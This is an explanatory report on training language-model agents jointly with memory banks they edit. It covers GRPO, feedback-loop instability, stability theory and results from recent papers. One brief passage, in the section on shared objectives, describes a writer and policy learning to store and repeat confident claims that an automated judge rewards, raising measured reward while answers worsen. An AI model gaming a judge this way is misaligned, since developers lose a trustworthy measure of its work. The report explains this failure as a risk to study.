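# Training an agent together with the memory it edits: instability, feedback loops and safeguards

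## What does it mean to train an agent together with a memory it edits?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over several steps. The model reads an observation, chooses an action such as a search query or a typed command, reads the result, and continues until the task ends or the steps run out. Most agents then reset, losing whatever they picked up during the task before the next one begins. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an episodic contract.

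Developers have two main ways to help an agent retain what it learns from experience. They can store it outside the model, as text that goes back into the prompt when a similar task comes up. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, note that stored advice can correct a recurring mistake at once, but only if the model can understand and apply it. Weight updates improve behaviour more broadly, but progress is slow when a task gives only a single score at the end. Some recent systems combine the two by training the model while it reads from a memory that is also changing. When the model and the memory each change in response to the other,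 the process is called co-adaptation.

### The parts

The policy is the model that acts or answers, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs. The memory bank is a store outside the model's weights that persists across tasks and whose entries can be added, rewritten or deleted. A writer, which some papers call an extractor or a memory manager, decides what enters the bank and how to change it. A retriever selects stored entries for the current task. The reader is the policy when it uses those entries, and is also called the actor, executor or answer model. One model can fill several of these roles, or each role can have its own model.

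The writer's job has two parts, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call formation and evolution in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. Formation turns the by-products of a task into candidate entries. Evolution fits these candidates into the existing bank by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little use.

Entries also differ in how much they have been processed. A raw episode is an unsummarised record of what the agent saw, did and achieved on one task. Consolidation rewrites several past episodes into a shorter general lesson. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, describe how episodic records accumulate and reflection distils them into facts and skills. Consolidation saves space, but a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and, as Ding and colleagues warn, still do well on aggregate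 tests of recall.

### Once round the loop

*ALFWorld* (2020) introduced a text version of a household simulator, and many memory experiments use it. The agent reads a goal, such as "put a clean plate on the dining table", and issues commands like go to, clean, heat and cool. The following run with that goal is invented, but the sequence is typical.

1. The retriever picks an entry from the bank: "Look for plates in the cabinets first." The entry joins the goal and the description of the room in the prompt.
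2. The policy makes four separate attempts from that prompt. In this kitchen the plate is on a countertop. Two attempts give up on the cabinets in time, find the plate, wash it and deliver it. The other two go on opening cabinets until they run out of steps.
3. The environment returns a reward of 1 for each finished attempt and 0 for each unfinished one.
4. The writer compares the attempts and revises the entry: "Check the countertops before opening cabinets."
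5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, making the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
6. The next task asks for a clean mug. The retriever returns the revised entry, and a slightly different policy reads it.

Ye and Yu's system, JERP, runs nearly this loop. It trains only the policy. The writer is a frozen language model that compares the latest group of eight attempts with earlier successes on the same task and returns edits in a fixed format: add a rule, edit one, vote one up or down, or merge several. The retriever, which is also not trained, selects the highest-scoring rules up to a set number. A merged rule takes the best score among its sources, and a rule whose score falls too low is removed from the bank. The bank persists throughout training, but each task has its own pool of rules, so an edit has no effect until training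 returns to that task. JERP also reverses the order of steps 4 and 5 and uses the same attempts for both, so the policy has already changed by the time the writer processes the attempts it produced.

The edit in step 4 affects the agent in two ways. First, it changes later inputs, so the agent facing the mug task reads different advice and acts differently, even if its weights never change. Restoring the old wording would undo this effect. Second, the edit changes the attempts used to train the weights. With the new entry in the prompt, most attempts begin at the countertops, so the policy gets plenty of practice at what follows and hardly any at searching cabinets. Training can neither encourage nor discourage an action that no attempt contains. If the writer deletes the entry a thousand tasks later, that restores the prompt but doesn't reverse the weight updates.

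### The objective

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward over tasks, retrieved memories and the policy's actions:

```
J(θ, M) = E[ R(τ) ]

where   d ~ p(d)              a task
        m ~ μ(m | d, M)       the retrieved memories
        τ ~ π(τ | d, m; θ)    the resulting attempt
```

J is the score to maximise, θ (theta) stands for the policy's weights, and M is the current contents of the memory bank. E means the average over all the random draws listed below it, and "~" means "drawn from". The task d comes from a distribution p(d), which sets how often each kind of task appears. The retriever μ (mu) uses the task to select one or more entries, m, from the bank. The policy π reads d and m and produces an attempt τ (tau), the whole sequence of its actions and the observations the environment returns. R(τ) is the reward for that attempt. *Complementary RL* (Muhtar,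 Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this form. Ye and Yu write theirs as a function of both the weights and the rule pool to show that the two are coupled. A change in θ alters how the agent interprets a given prompt, and a change in the bank alters the prompt that the agent acts on with the same θ.

The formula treats θ and M alike, but in practice they are updated very differently. The weights are numbers, so the algorithm can estimate which small change would raise J and make it. The bank holds text, and Ye and Yu leave rule edits to a prompted model because they found them hard to express as a numerical optimisation problem. Nothing in that step guarantees that an edit raises J. M also can't be chosen freely, because its contents depend on what earlier versions of the policy did and how the writer interpreted it. The formula is best read as describing a single moment, with the bank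 held fixed.

### From a score to a weight change

A raw reward is a poor guide to how the weights should move. On an easy task almost every attempt scores 1, including clumsy ones. Training therefore relies on the advantage, which in the words of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures "how much better a specific action is than the average at a given state". Older methods usually train a second model to estimate that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without one. It samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline:

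```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The four attempts at the plate task scored 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation gets ±0.87.) Every action in a successful attempt receives the same +1, including the unhelpful cabinet searches before the agent found the plate. The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. JERP, like most implementations, limits the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

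A memory edit can create or remove this signal. If all four attempts succeed with the revised entry, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task provides no signal for updating the weights. If an edit turns four failures into one success and three failures, the advantages become about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, and training on that task begins to update the policy. The advantages do not measure whether the entry itself helped, because all the attempts in a JERP group read the same rules and none is compared with an attempt made without them.

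### Memory as part of the decision process

The standard mathematical model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, add a memory space and call the result a memory-based Markov decision process. A memory here is a finite collection of past cases, each made up of a state, an action and the reward that followed. The agent's overall behaviour then combines the retriever and the language model:

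```
π(a | s, M) = sum over cases c in M of   μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)
```

The probability that the agent takes action a in state s, given the memory bank M, is a sum over the cases in the bank. Each case c contributes the probability that the retriever picks it times the probability that the language model takes action a after reading it. Suppose the bank holds two entries, one favouring countertops and one favouring cabinets. The retriever picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The model goes to a countertop with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.3 after reading the second, so the overall probability is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. If the retriever started picking the two entries equally often, this would drop to 0.60. The same drop could occur if the memory writer reworded the first entry, or if a weight update made the model rely less on the entries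 it reads. Someone watching only the agent's behaviour could not tell which of these three changes had caused the drop.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, the agent adds the new case to memory after each step and leaves the old ones unchanged. An agent that edits its memory needs a more general rule, in which the writer produces the next bank from the current bank and the latest attempts, and can rewrite or delete existing cases.

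### The bank and the replay buffer

Reinforcement learning used stores of past experience, called replay buffers, long before language-model agents existed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the replay buffer as a "memory bank", but a replay buffer serves a different purpose from the memory an agent edits. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes how the buffer stores transitions (a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state), which the training algorithm samples in small batches to update a neural network. When the buffer is full, new transitions typically overwrite the oldest. Some versions change how often the algorithm samples a given transition, but the agent does not normally rewrite what the transition contains.

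A bad entry in a memory bank goes straight into the agent's prompt. The policy never reads a replay buffer, so a bad record there can do harm only through the weights, and emptying the buffer would not change the agent's next prompt. *Memento* has both a case bank that its planning model reads and a separate buffer for training the retriever. JERP has a third kind of store, a collection of successful raw episodes that the writer consults but the policy does not see.

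### Four degrees of coupling

Systems that go by the name of learning memory differ a great deal in what actually learns.

In the loosest arrangement, the model stays frozen and only the memory bank changes, so edits affect the agent only through its later inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *MemRL* that such a system's estimates of each entry's usefulness converge on average if the model is frozen and the mix of tasks is constant. Training the model removes the first condition. A frozen model can still gain a fair amount from notes. In Ye and Yu's ALFWorld comparison, an agent that wrote itself reflections after earlier attempts succeeded on 21.8% of tasks, against 12.8% for one that kept nothing between attempts.

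A second degree adds a trained retriever. In one version of *Memento*, a small network learns to predict whether a stored case will help with the current task. The language models that plan and act stay frozen, while the case bank persists and grows. *CoEvo-Mem* (2026) trains a small router to correct a frozen model's choices about where to search, and also revises the values and links attached to stored memories. This is enough to create a feedback loop even with the language models frozen, because retrieval determines which memories receive feedback, and that feedback changes what the system retrieves next.

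When the writer is trained and the reader is frozen, training changes only how the memory is edited. *Mem-α* (2025) trains a model to insert, update and delete entries as it works through a series of conversations. A separate question-answering process then tests the finished memory to supply the reward. Entries carry over between conversations within a series, but each series starts with an empty memory. *MemChain* (2026) also trains only the memory component, but it rewrites up to 24 retrieved memories for each question. Because it does not edit a lasting memory bank, it is weak evidence about what happens when edits accumulate.

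At the tightest of the four degrees, the writer and policy train together over a persistent memory bank, as Muhtar and colleagues do with two separate models. JERP fits none of the four because it trains only its policy, not its writer.

A result at one degree may not hold at another, even on the same task. *MemLife* (2026) compares training the writer of a persistent memory with training its reader, using questions about long first-person video recordings. Training the reader brought further gains on the kind of data used in training. On an outside benchmark, it improved recall but did not reliably improve accuracy, and training only the writer gave the most accurate answers. When the reader was rewarded for accuracy alone, it learned to answer after a single search, which raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on the outside benchmark.

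JERP's results show why it matters whether the policy is changing. The full system reached 61.5% on ALFWorld, against 57.8% for GRPO without a rule pool. These are averages over three runs, so the gap is suggestive at best, and plain GRPO did better on two of the six task types. Ye and Yu also tried a version that built its rules once, early in training, and never revised them. Its success rate kept rising, but more slowly than the full system's, and stayed lower throughout. They attribute this to the changing policy, which makes new mistakes that the old rules do not address. If the policy had been frozen too, the rules would have continued to fit it as well as they did when they were written.

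## Why can two learners that are each improving make the whole system unstable?

In Ye and Yu's test with fixed rules, only the policy was learning. If the writer or retriever also learns, each learner calculates its next update as though the other will stay the same, but the other has changed by the time the update takes effect. The system can therefore get worse even when each calculation is correct.

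### A memory's value depends on the policy that reads it

In an invented example, an agent's memory contains the entry "Check the countertops before opening cabinets." Early in training, the agent finishes 50% of kitchen tasks with the entry in its prompt and 20% without it, so the entry raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. After much practice, the agent has learned to check countertops without being told, and it finishes 85% of tasks without the entry. With the entry it finishes 80%, because the advice now causes a detour whenever the object is in a cabinet. The entry now lowers the success rate by 5 points, even though its wording hasn't changed.

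A stored estimate of the entry's usefulness will lag behind this change. If the bank averages over 90 early uses at +30 and 10 recent ones at −5, the estimate is still +26.5, and the retriever keeps ranking the entry highly. Averaging reduces random error, but here the early results all overstate the entry's current usefulness, so the estimate is biased. This is why the convergence proof in *MemRL* requires a frozen model.

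The policy has the same problem in reverse, because it is updated on attempts that read the current memory bank, but its next attempts will read a later version. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the damage for a system with a trained writer. It uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, to measure how far an update to the writer shifts the distribution of memories. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss of a reader with fixed weights can change by at most this distance, so a shift of 0.1 in the memories can raise it by up to 0.1.

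*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose weights stay fixed and that adapt only through their context. It describes stored experience as having a lifetime. Experience can mislead after the environment changes and become useful again if the old conditions return. One of the causes it lists is a change in the policy that generated the experience. In co-adaptation, this cause is always present because training changes the policy.

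### Two sources of error in a remembered return

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this bias. Its system, JitRL, freezes the model's weights and keeps a memory bank across attempts. Each record in the bank holds a state, an action and a return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. To choose an action, JitRL retrieves the most similar past states and averages the returns that followed each candidate action. It then raises or lowers the model's preference for each action according to how that average compares with the average over all the retrieved records. The agent's behaviour therefore changes as the bank grows, even though the model does not.

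Write Q(s, a; π) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The current policy is π_t. Record i describes a stored state S_i and dates from an earlier policy π_i. The error in JitRL's estimate is then an average, over the retrieved records, of three terms:

```
estimate − true value under the current policy  =  average over i of

      Q(S_i, a; π_i) − Q(s, a; π_i)       state mismatch
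   +  Q(s, a; π_i)   − Q(s, a; π_t)       policy drift
   +  random noise
```

State mismatch arises because the remembered kitchen differs slightly from the current one. Policy drift would remain even if the two kitchens were identical, because the return from opening a cabinet depends on what the agent does next, and the current agent may act differently from the one that made the record.

More data reduces mismatch and noise, but it doesn't correct the bias from older policies. As the bank fills up, the nearest stored states get closer to the current one. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of records averaged, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 per record, averaging 25 records reduces the noise to about 0.1 and averaging 2,500 reduces it to about 0.01. If the older policies earned 0.2 less from the action than the current policy would, both averages are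 still 0.2 too low.

Li and colleagues assume that the drift term goes to zero over time. They define drift as the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the current policy and any policy that generated a retrieved record. They also assume that similar policies earn similar returns. Under these assumptions and some standard ones about coverage, they prove that the estimates track the current policy's true values.

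The proof relies heavily on the slow-drift assumption, but does not derive it from the way JitRL works. The assumption is about the agent's own behaviour, which the memory is steering. Small steps are not enough to satisfy it, because a policy that changes a little less each day can still change a lot in total. The assumption would then fail whenever the retriever returned a record from the first week.

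JitRL improves in practice. Over 50 episodes of the text game *Zork 1*, it averaged 53.0 points and finished on 69, while the same frozen model without memory averaged 8.5 and finished on 10. Li and colleagues also found that JitRL's scores varied less in later episodes, which is consistent with a stabilising policy. But scores are only an indirect sign of drift, and JitRL limits drift by penalising policies that move far from the frozen model. That constraint weakens if the model's weights are trained too, because the model itself then changes.

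### What a write is worth

The same dependence appears when reading and writing are treated as one decision problem, as *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes. At each step, the memory system chooses a read action, which selects information for the present task, and a write action, which adds entries, deletes them, or does both. An update counts as a deletion followed by an addition. The next state depends on both actions and on new information outside the system's control, such as the user's next request. The aim is to maximise the discounted sum of future benefits.

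The read policy optimizes for immediate relevance, but a write may not help until many interactions later. Each proposed write therefore comes with an estimate of its long-term value and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A further policy evaluates the proposals and can block a risky deletion. Because the long-term value is an expectation over everything the system will do afterwards, including how it will read, the value of adding a given entry changes when the read policy changes.

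Sun and colleagues give a conceptual account, with no new algorithm or trained components, that treats reads as transient because a read leaves the memory bank unchanged. This simplification fails when the agent and memory are trained together. Once the attempt that follows a read is used to train the policy, the read has a lasting effect on the weights. A retriever that selects memories only for the current question is then also choosing training data, without any estimate of how training on that data will affect the policy.

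*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a similar pair of operations in reinforcement learning terms. It combines a frozen language model with a persistent library of skills, and treats reading a skill as policy improvement and writing as policy evaluation. After a success, the system raises the skill's usefulness score. After a failure, it rewrites the skill's files. Classical policy iteration also alternates between evaluation and improvement, but it keeps the policy fixed during evaluation. In *Memento-Skills*, the skill files are part of the policy, so rewriting them after a failure changes the policy being evaluated.

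### A worked example with two numbers

The arithmetic of two interacting learners is easiest to see with one number for each. This is an illustration and not a model of language-model training. Let p stand for the policy and m for the memory, and suppose each learner climbs its own score:

```
policy's score    −p²/2 − 3mp      gradient in p:   −p − 3m
memory's score    −m²/2 + 3pm      gradient in m:   −m + 3p
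```

For a given m, the best policy is p = −3m. For a given p, the best memory is m = 3p. Both hold only at p = 0 and m = 0, so this is the only point where neither learner would move, but they may not reach it.

Suppose both learners take a step of size 0.3 at the same moment:

```
new p = p + 0.3(−p − 3m) = 0.7p − 0.9m
new m = m + 0.3(−m + 3p) = 0.9p + 0.7m
```

Squaring the new values of p and m and adding them gives (0.49 + 0.81)(p² + m²), because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the resting point therefore grows by a factor of 1.3 at every step, and the distance by √1.3, or about 1.14, so the pair spirals outwards.

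Yet each learner moves in a direction that improves its own score. At p = 0 and m = 1, the memory's score is −0.5. Its step to m = 0.7 would raise the score to −0.245 if the policy stayed at 0. But the policy moves to −0.9 at the same time, so the memory's score falls to −2.135.

Now let them take turns, with the memory responding to the policy's new position:

```
new p = 0.7p − 0.9m
new m = 0.7m + 0.9(new p) = 0.63p − 0.11m
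```

The eigenvalues of this pair of equations determine whether the distance grows or shrinks over many rounds. Their product is the determinant, 0.7 × (−0.11) + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.49. They are a complex pair of equal size, so each has size √0.49 = 0.7. Individual rounds vary, but over many rounds the distance is multiplied by 0.7 per round on average.

The system diverges if each side finishes learning before the other begins. The policy moves to −3m, and the memory then moves to three times the policy's value, or −9m. Each round therefore multiplies m by −9. Starting from m = 1, the next values are −9, 81 and −729.

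Taking smaller simultaneous steps also stabilizes the system. With a step size of 0.1, p becomes 0.9p − 0.3m and m becomes 0.3p + 0.9m, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, and the distance by about 0.95. The table gives this distance, starting from p = 0 and m = 1.

| Schedule | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Long-run factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
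| Both at once, step 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| In turns, step 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| In turns, each solved fully | 9.49 | 85.4 | 768 | 9 |
| Both at once, step 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

In this example, simultaneous updates converge for any step size below 0.2, and single alternating steps converge for any step size below 0.5. Alternating therefore allows larger steps but still has a limit. Training each side to completion before switching is equivalent to taking alternating steps of size 1, which is above that limit, so this schedule can be the least stable of the three.

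### When both learners have the same objective

The spiral depends on a conflict. Raising m pushes p down, and raising p pushes m up. No single score could produce both gradients, because with a shared score the two cross effects would have to be equal. Suppose instead that the policy and the memory both maximise the same J, the expected reward. If each update is exact and they take turns, the reward cannot fall:

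```
J(new p, new m)  ≥  J(new p, old m)  ≥  J(old p, old m)
```

If two learners share a score J and take turns making changes that raise J or leave it the same, J can't fall. The argument needs both the shared score and the turns. Suppose the policy sets p, the memory sets m, and their shared score is −(p + m − 1)², which is highest when p + m = 1. If both start at zero and update at the same time, each moves to 1 to make up the whole shortfall. Their sum is now 2, which is 1 above the target, so both go back to zero on the next update. If they take turns, the policy moves to 1 and the memory has nothing left to correct.

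Exact updates are harder to achieve in practice, because an agent estimates J from a handful of attempts and a text edit isn't guaranteed to improve it. Even with perfect updates, the policy and the memory writer can get stuck at a poor point that neither can escape by changing on its own. If the policy ignores its memory, writing better entries doesn't raise J, and while the entries are poor, reading them doesn't raise J either.

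The inequality also doesn't guarantee progress toward the developer's real goal, because J is only the measured reward. If an automated judge gives high marks to confident answers whether or not they are right, the writer can store confident claims and the policy can learn to repeat them. Each update then raises J while the answers get worse.

### What SAGE's theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues apply the turn-taking argument to a memory system, with an allowance for error. Their system, SAGE, stores memory as a graph of entities and documents, and trains a writer and a reader. The writer builds the graph and is trained with GRPO. The reader, which this report would call a retriever, is a graph neural network that picks out evidence. A separate language model writes the answer and is not updated during the training rounds. In each round, the writer trains first, with a reward based on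 what the fixed reader retrieves. The reader then trains on new graphs from the updated writer. In the question-answering experiments, the writer builds a graph from the documents supplied with each question, so these experiments do not test a single memory bank that accumulates edits.

Let θ be the writer's weights, φ the reader's, and J(θ, φ) their joint utility. The theorem starts from two inequalities:

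```
writer's turn:   J(θ_new, φ_old) ≥ J(θ_old, φ_old) + gain_W − error_W
reader's turn:   J(θ_new, φ_new) ≥ J(θ_new, φ_old) + gain_R − error_R
```

By the theorem, a full round raises J by at least the two gains minus the two errors, so the round is guaranteed to help only if the total gain exceeds the total error. With gains of 0.04 and 0.03 and errors of 0.02 and 0.06, the lower bound is −0.01, so the system may or may not have improved.

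Both inequalities are assumptions, and the proof just adds them together. It does not show that GRPO produces a gain of any particular size, or that the errors stay small. The reader's error may be large because J is built from the writer's reward, while the reader trains on different losses, for classifying and ranking entities. The writer's reward combines evidence coverage, precision and whether the answer can be deduced from the evidence.

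A second theorem covers the case where the reader's feedback is mistaken. If the reward computed through the reader is always within b of the memory's true usefulness, then a measured gain of Δ means a true gain of at least Δ − 2b. The bound is subtracted twice because the reward may be too low by b for the old graph and too high by b for the new one. With b = 0.03, a measured gain of 0.05 could be a true loss of 0.01. The bound has to hold for every graph the writer might produce, including kinds that are new to the reader.

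A better-calibrated reader should therefore make the writer's training more reliable, but Wang and colleagues' comparison showed hardly any effect. When feedback came from a fine-tuned reader instead of a pretrained one, the writer's precision fell from 0.838 to 0.824 and its recall from 0.818 to 0.813. The share of questions whose answer a judge could deduce from the retrieved text rose from 0.510 to 0.512.

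Training both parts still makes sense, because even a better reader cannot retrieve evidence that the writer never recorded, and an old reader may handle a better writer's graphs badly. SAGE's results mostly rose over two rounds. On the question set *MuSiQue*, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 28.0% to 32.2% and then to 34.2%. On *HotpotQA*, it rose from 51.3% to 60.4%, then fell to 56.1%, although F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose in both rounds.

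The paper shows only a weak form of stability over many rounds. It bounds the total change in the reader's document scores by the sum of the changes made in each round. If every round can shift the scores by 0.01, a hundred rounds can shift them by 1. This bound rules out a sudden jump, but the system could still drift steadily and never settle.

### When does retraining settle?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general stability condition for models that alter the data they will later train on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears when the model with weights θ is in use. Retraining means repeatedly finding the best model for the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its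 own data returns the same model.

Their main theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the weights. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the weights change. The curvature γ is how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and a steep loss holds the best model in place when the data shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

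```
ε × β / γ
```

If this value is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), explains that the improvement on fixed data has to outweigh the shift caused by deploying the new model.

The two-number example fits this theorem exactly, with the memory as the policy's data. Since m = 3p, the memory moves three units for each unit the policy moves, so ε = 3. The policy's gradient changes by three units for each unit of memory, so β = 3, and the curvature γ is 1. The product εβ is 9, the size of the multiplier found by solving each side fully.

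Above the threshold, retraining can cycle forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. They also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss has no curvature, even a very small sensitivity can produce an endless cycle.

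A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In another of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a basic bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, retraining from a weight of zero gives weights of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. The weight with the lowest loss, counting its effect on the coin, is 0.33. The stable weight's loss is only slightly higher here (0.1875 against 0.1833). The theory limits the distance between stable and optimal models when the sensitivity is low and the curvature high, but strong feedback can leave them far apart.

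An agent with an editable memory satisfies few of these conditions. A language model's loss is not strongly convex, meaning that it does not have the required curvature at every point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that are not strongly convex, but it relies on different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. The 2020 theory also requires the same weights to produce the same data whenever they are used, but with a persistent memory bank, the same weights behave differently before and after an edit.

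Text edits can also make the response abrupt, because deleting one line or swapping one retrieved entry for another changes the whole prompt at once. Wang and colleagues show that only entries near the retriever's cut-off can be swapped. If no score moves by more than 0.02, only entries within 0.04 of the cut-off can enter or leave the selection. But such a swap can still bring in opposite advice, so no one can compute ε × β / γ for such an agent to determine whether it is safe. According to the theory, it should still help to weaken the effect of each policy change on the bank, or to add a penalty that holds the policy near a reference, as JERP does.

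More recent work replaces the single stable model with a mixture of models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced is stable on average, however the data respond. The result also holds for several learners whose data depend on one another, and for data that depend on the whole history of past models. Both settings are closer to an agent with a memory bank. But their regret bounds cover convex losses, and the guarantee applies to the mixture, so the latest model on its own may still be unstable.

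Their method stops the 1, 0, 1, 0 oscillation by training on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Starting from 0, the predictions go 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and approach 1/2. This has a drawback for an agent that uses memory, because the older attempts that damp the cycle come from policies the agent no longer follows.

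## What has gone wrong when both were trained at once?

Muhtar and colleagues ran into several failures while building Complementary RL, which trains a policy and a writer together. They fixed most of them but left one late collapse unresolved.

### How the two models learn

The policy is a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the writer is a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Before each attempt with memory, a retriever, which is not trained, finds the stored entry closest in meaning to the task description and adds it to the prompt. After the attempt, the writer reads the full record, the outcome and the retrieved entry. It can then add a new entry, update the retrieved one or leave the memory bank unchanged. Every five training steps, the writer also goes through the whole bank in chunks, merging overlapping entries and discarding others.

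The policy learns from the outcomes of its attempts through GRPO, and the writer learns from the same outcomes. An entry's reward is the average over the attempts it guides, counting +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, so three successes and one failure give +0.5. The writer's advantage is this reward minus the mean over a batch of 64 entries. Because the batch mixes tasks, a useless entry for an easy task can get a higher advantage than a good entry for a hard one.

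Each model updates without waiting for the other, so the guarantee for learners that take turns does not apply to this system.

### Fixed banks and fixed writers

Muhtar and colleagues began with a pilot in MiniHack Room, a small dungeon in which the agent sees only the neighbouring cells and must reach an exit past traps and monsters. They trained the policy in four ways: with no memory, with a fixed memory bank built beforehand, with a bank updated by a frozen writer, and with a bank updated by a writer that was also learning. The fixed bank gave the policy an early lead, which shrank as training went on. The frozen writer added little, and training the writer and the policy together worked best.

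The developers attribute the shrinking lead to a growing mismatch between the advice and the policy's current behavior, which fits the theory of policy drift. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent without memory learns the dungeon for itself, so even perfect advice helps less over time. The comparison between the two banks is also uneven, because a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the fixed one and the 4-billion-parameter writer maintained the other.

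A larger experiment trained one policy jointly on MiniHack Room, ALFWorld and WebShop. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. The table gives success rates, with the means recalculated from the task scores.

| Training | Memory at test time | MiniHack Room | WebShop | ALFWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only, no bank | No | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.737 |
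| Policy only, frozen writer | Yes | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.590 |
| Policy only, frozen writer | No | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.540 |
| Writer only, frozen policy | Not specified | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.330 |
| Policy and writer | Yes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.823 |
| Policy and writer | No | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.777 |

The paper reports a mean of 0.75 for the policy without a bank, but its task scores average 0.74. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the mean would still be below 0.75 if every score were 0.005 higher. The other five reported means are correct. Because of this error, Muhtar and colleagues understate the benefit of training both models. They report a gain of 7 points with memory at test time and 2 without, but the task scores give 8.7 and 4.0.

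The frozen writer did the most damage. A policy trained with its advice averaged 0.59, compared with 0.74 for a policy that never had any. Removing the bank at test time lowered the average further, to 0.54, so the bad advice had affected the weights. A frozen writer had been mildly useful in the single-task pilot, so mixing the tasks probably contributed to the harm. Muhtar and colleagues saw advice from one task contaminating another.

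Training only the writer left the agent at 0.33. The paper calls the improvement marginal, but its size is unclear because the table has no row for the untrained policy without memory.

With both models trained, removing the bank lowers the score by 3 points on MiniHack Room, 3 on WebShop and 8 on ALFWorld. The policy has learned much that it can use without notes, though not on every task. On ALFWorld it scores 0.74 without the bank, against 0.72 for ordinary training, a difference of about three of the 134 test tasks. The table doesn't report the spread across runs, so a gap that small may be chance.

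### Dependence on memory

Muhtar and colleagues at first included a retrieved memory entry in every training attempt. The policy stopped improving early, and they concluded that it was relying on the advice instead of learning from it. They then split each group of eight attempts at a task, providing an entry in four and none in the other four, so that the policy also got direct practice without memory.

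A policy can also learn to ignore its memory. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving-RL*, train a single model both to write short textual skills and to use them. When they trained only the use of skills, the model succeeded on 90.4% of ALFWorld tasks with skills in its prompt and 90.9% without them. They argue that the skills were too unreliable because the model had not been trained to write them, so the policy did best by learning to ignore them. Training both roles gave 96.0% with skills and 93.1% without. On task types left out of training, for which the agent could collect new skills at test time, the figures were 88.6% and 81.1%. These averages over five runs are good evidence that skill writing has to improve before the policy benefits from using the skills.

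Even a policy that uses its memory well may depend on the exact wording of the entries. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents from four methods that train a policy alongside a changing bank of skills, in six combinations of method and task. They froze each trained policy and let the retriever select the same entries as before, but had another language model alter the text of those entries. Some versions kept the meaning and changed the words, some left out steps or added irrelevant ones, and some gave the wrong strategy.

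The most harmful kind of alteration lowered scores by 4.9 to 12.6 points, which was 52% to 93% of what the bank had contributed. The largest loss came from rewording the advice without changing its meaning. An agent trained with ReSkill completed 76.9% of ALFWorld tasks with its own bank, 64.3% with the reworded advice, and 63.3% with no bank at all. With wrong advice it completed 65.4%, so rewording hurt this agent about as much as incorrect advice did.

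Feng and colleagues attribute this to such methods keeping edits that help the current policy, which gradually fits the bank to that policy. They prove that if the final bank is the best of all the rewrites considered, none of those rewrites can improve the policy's results. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but the measurements agree with it, since no type of content change produced a gain beyond noise in any of the six settings.

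They also ran earlier versions of each policy with the final bank and found that sensitivity to altered entries grew during training in five of the six settings. Part of that growth is unavoidable. Changing the wording of entries can't hurt a policy that gets nothing from its bank, so sensitivity will tend to rise as the bank becomes useful. Their second measure divides sensitivity by the policy's overall success rate, which corrects for general ability but not for the bank's growing usefulness.

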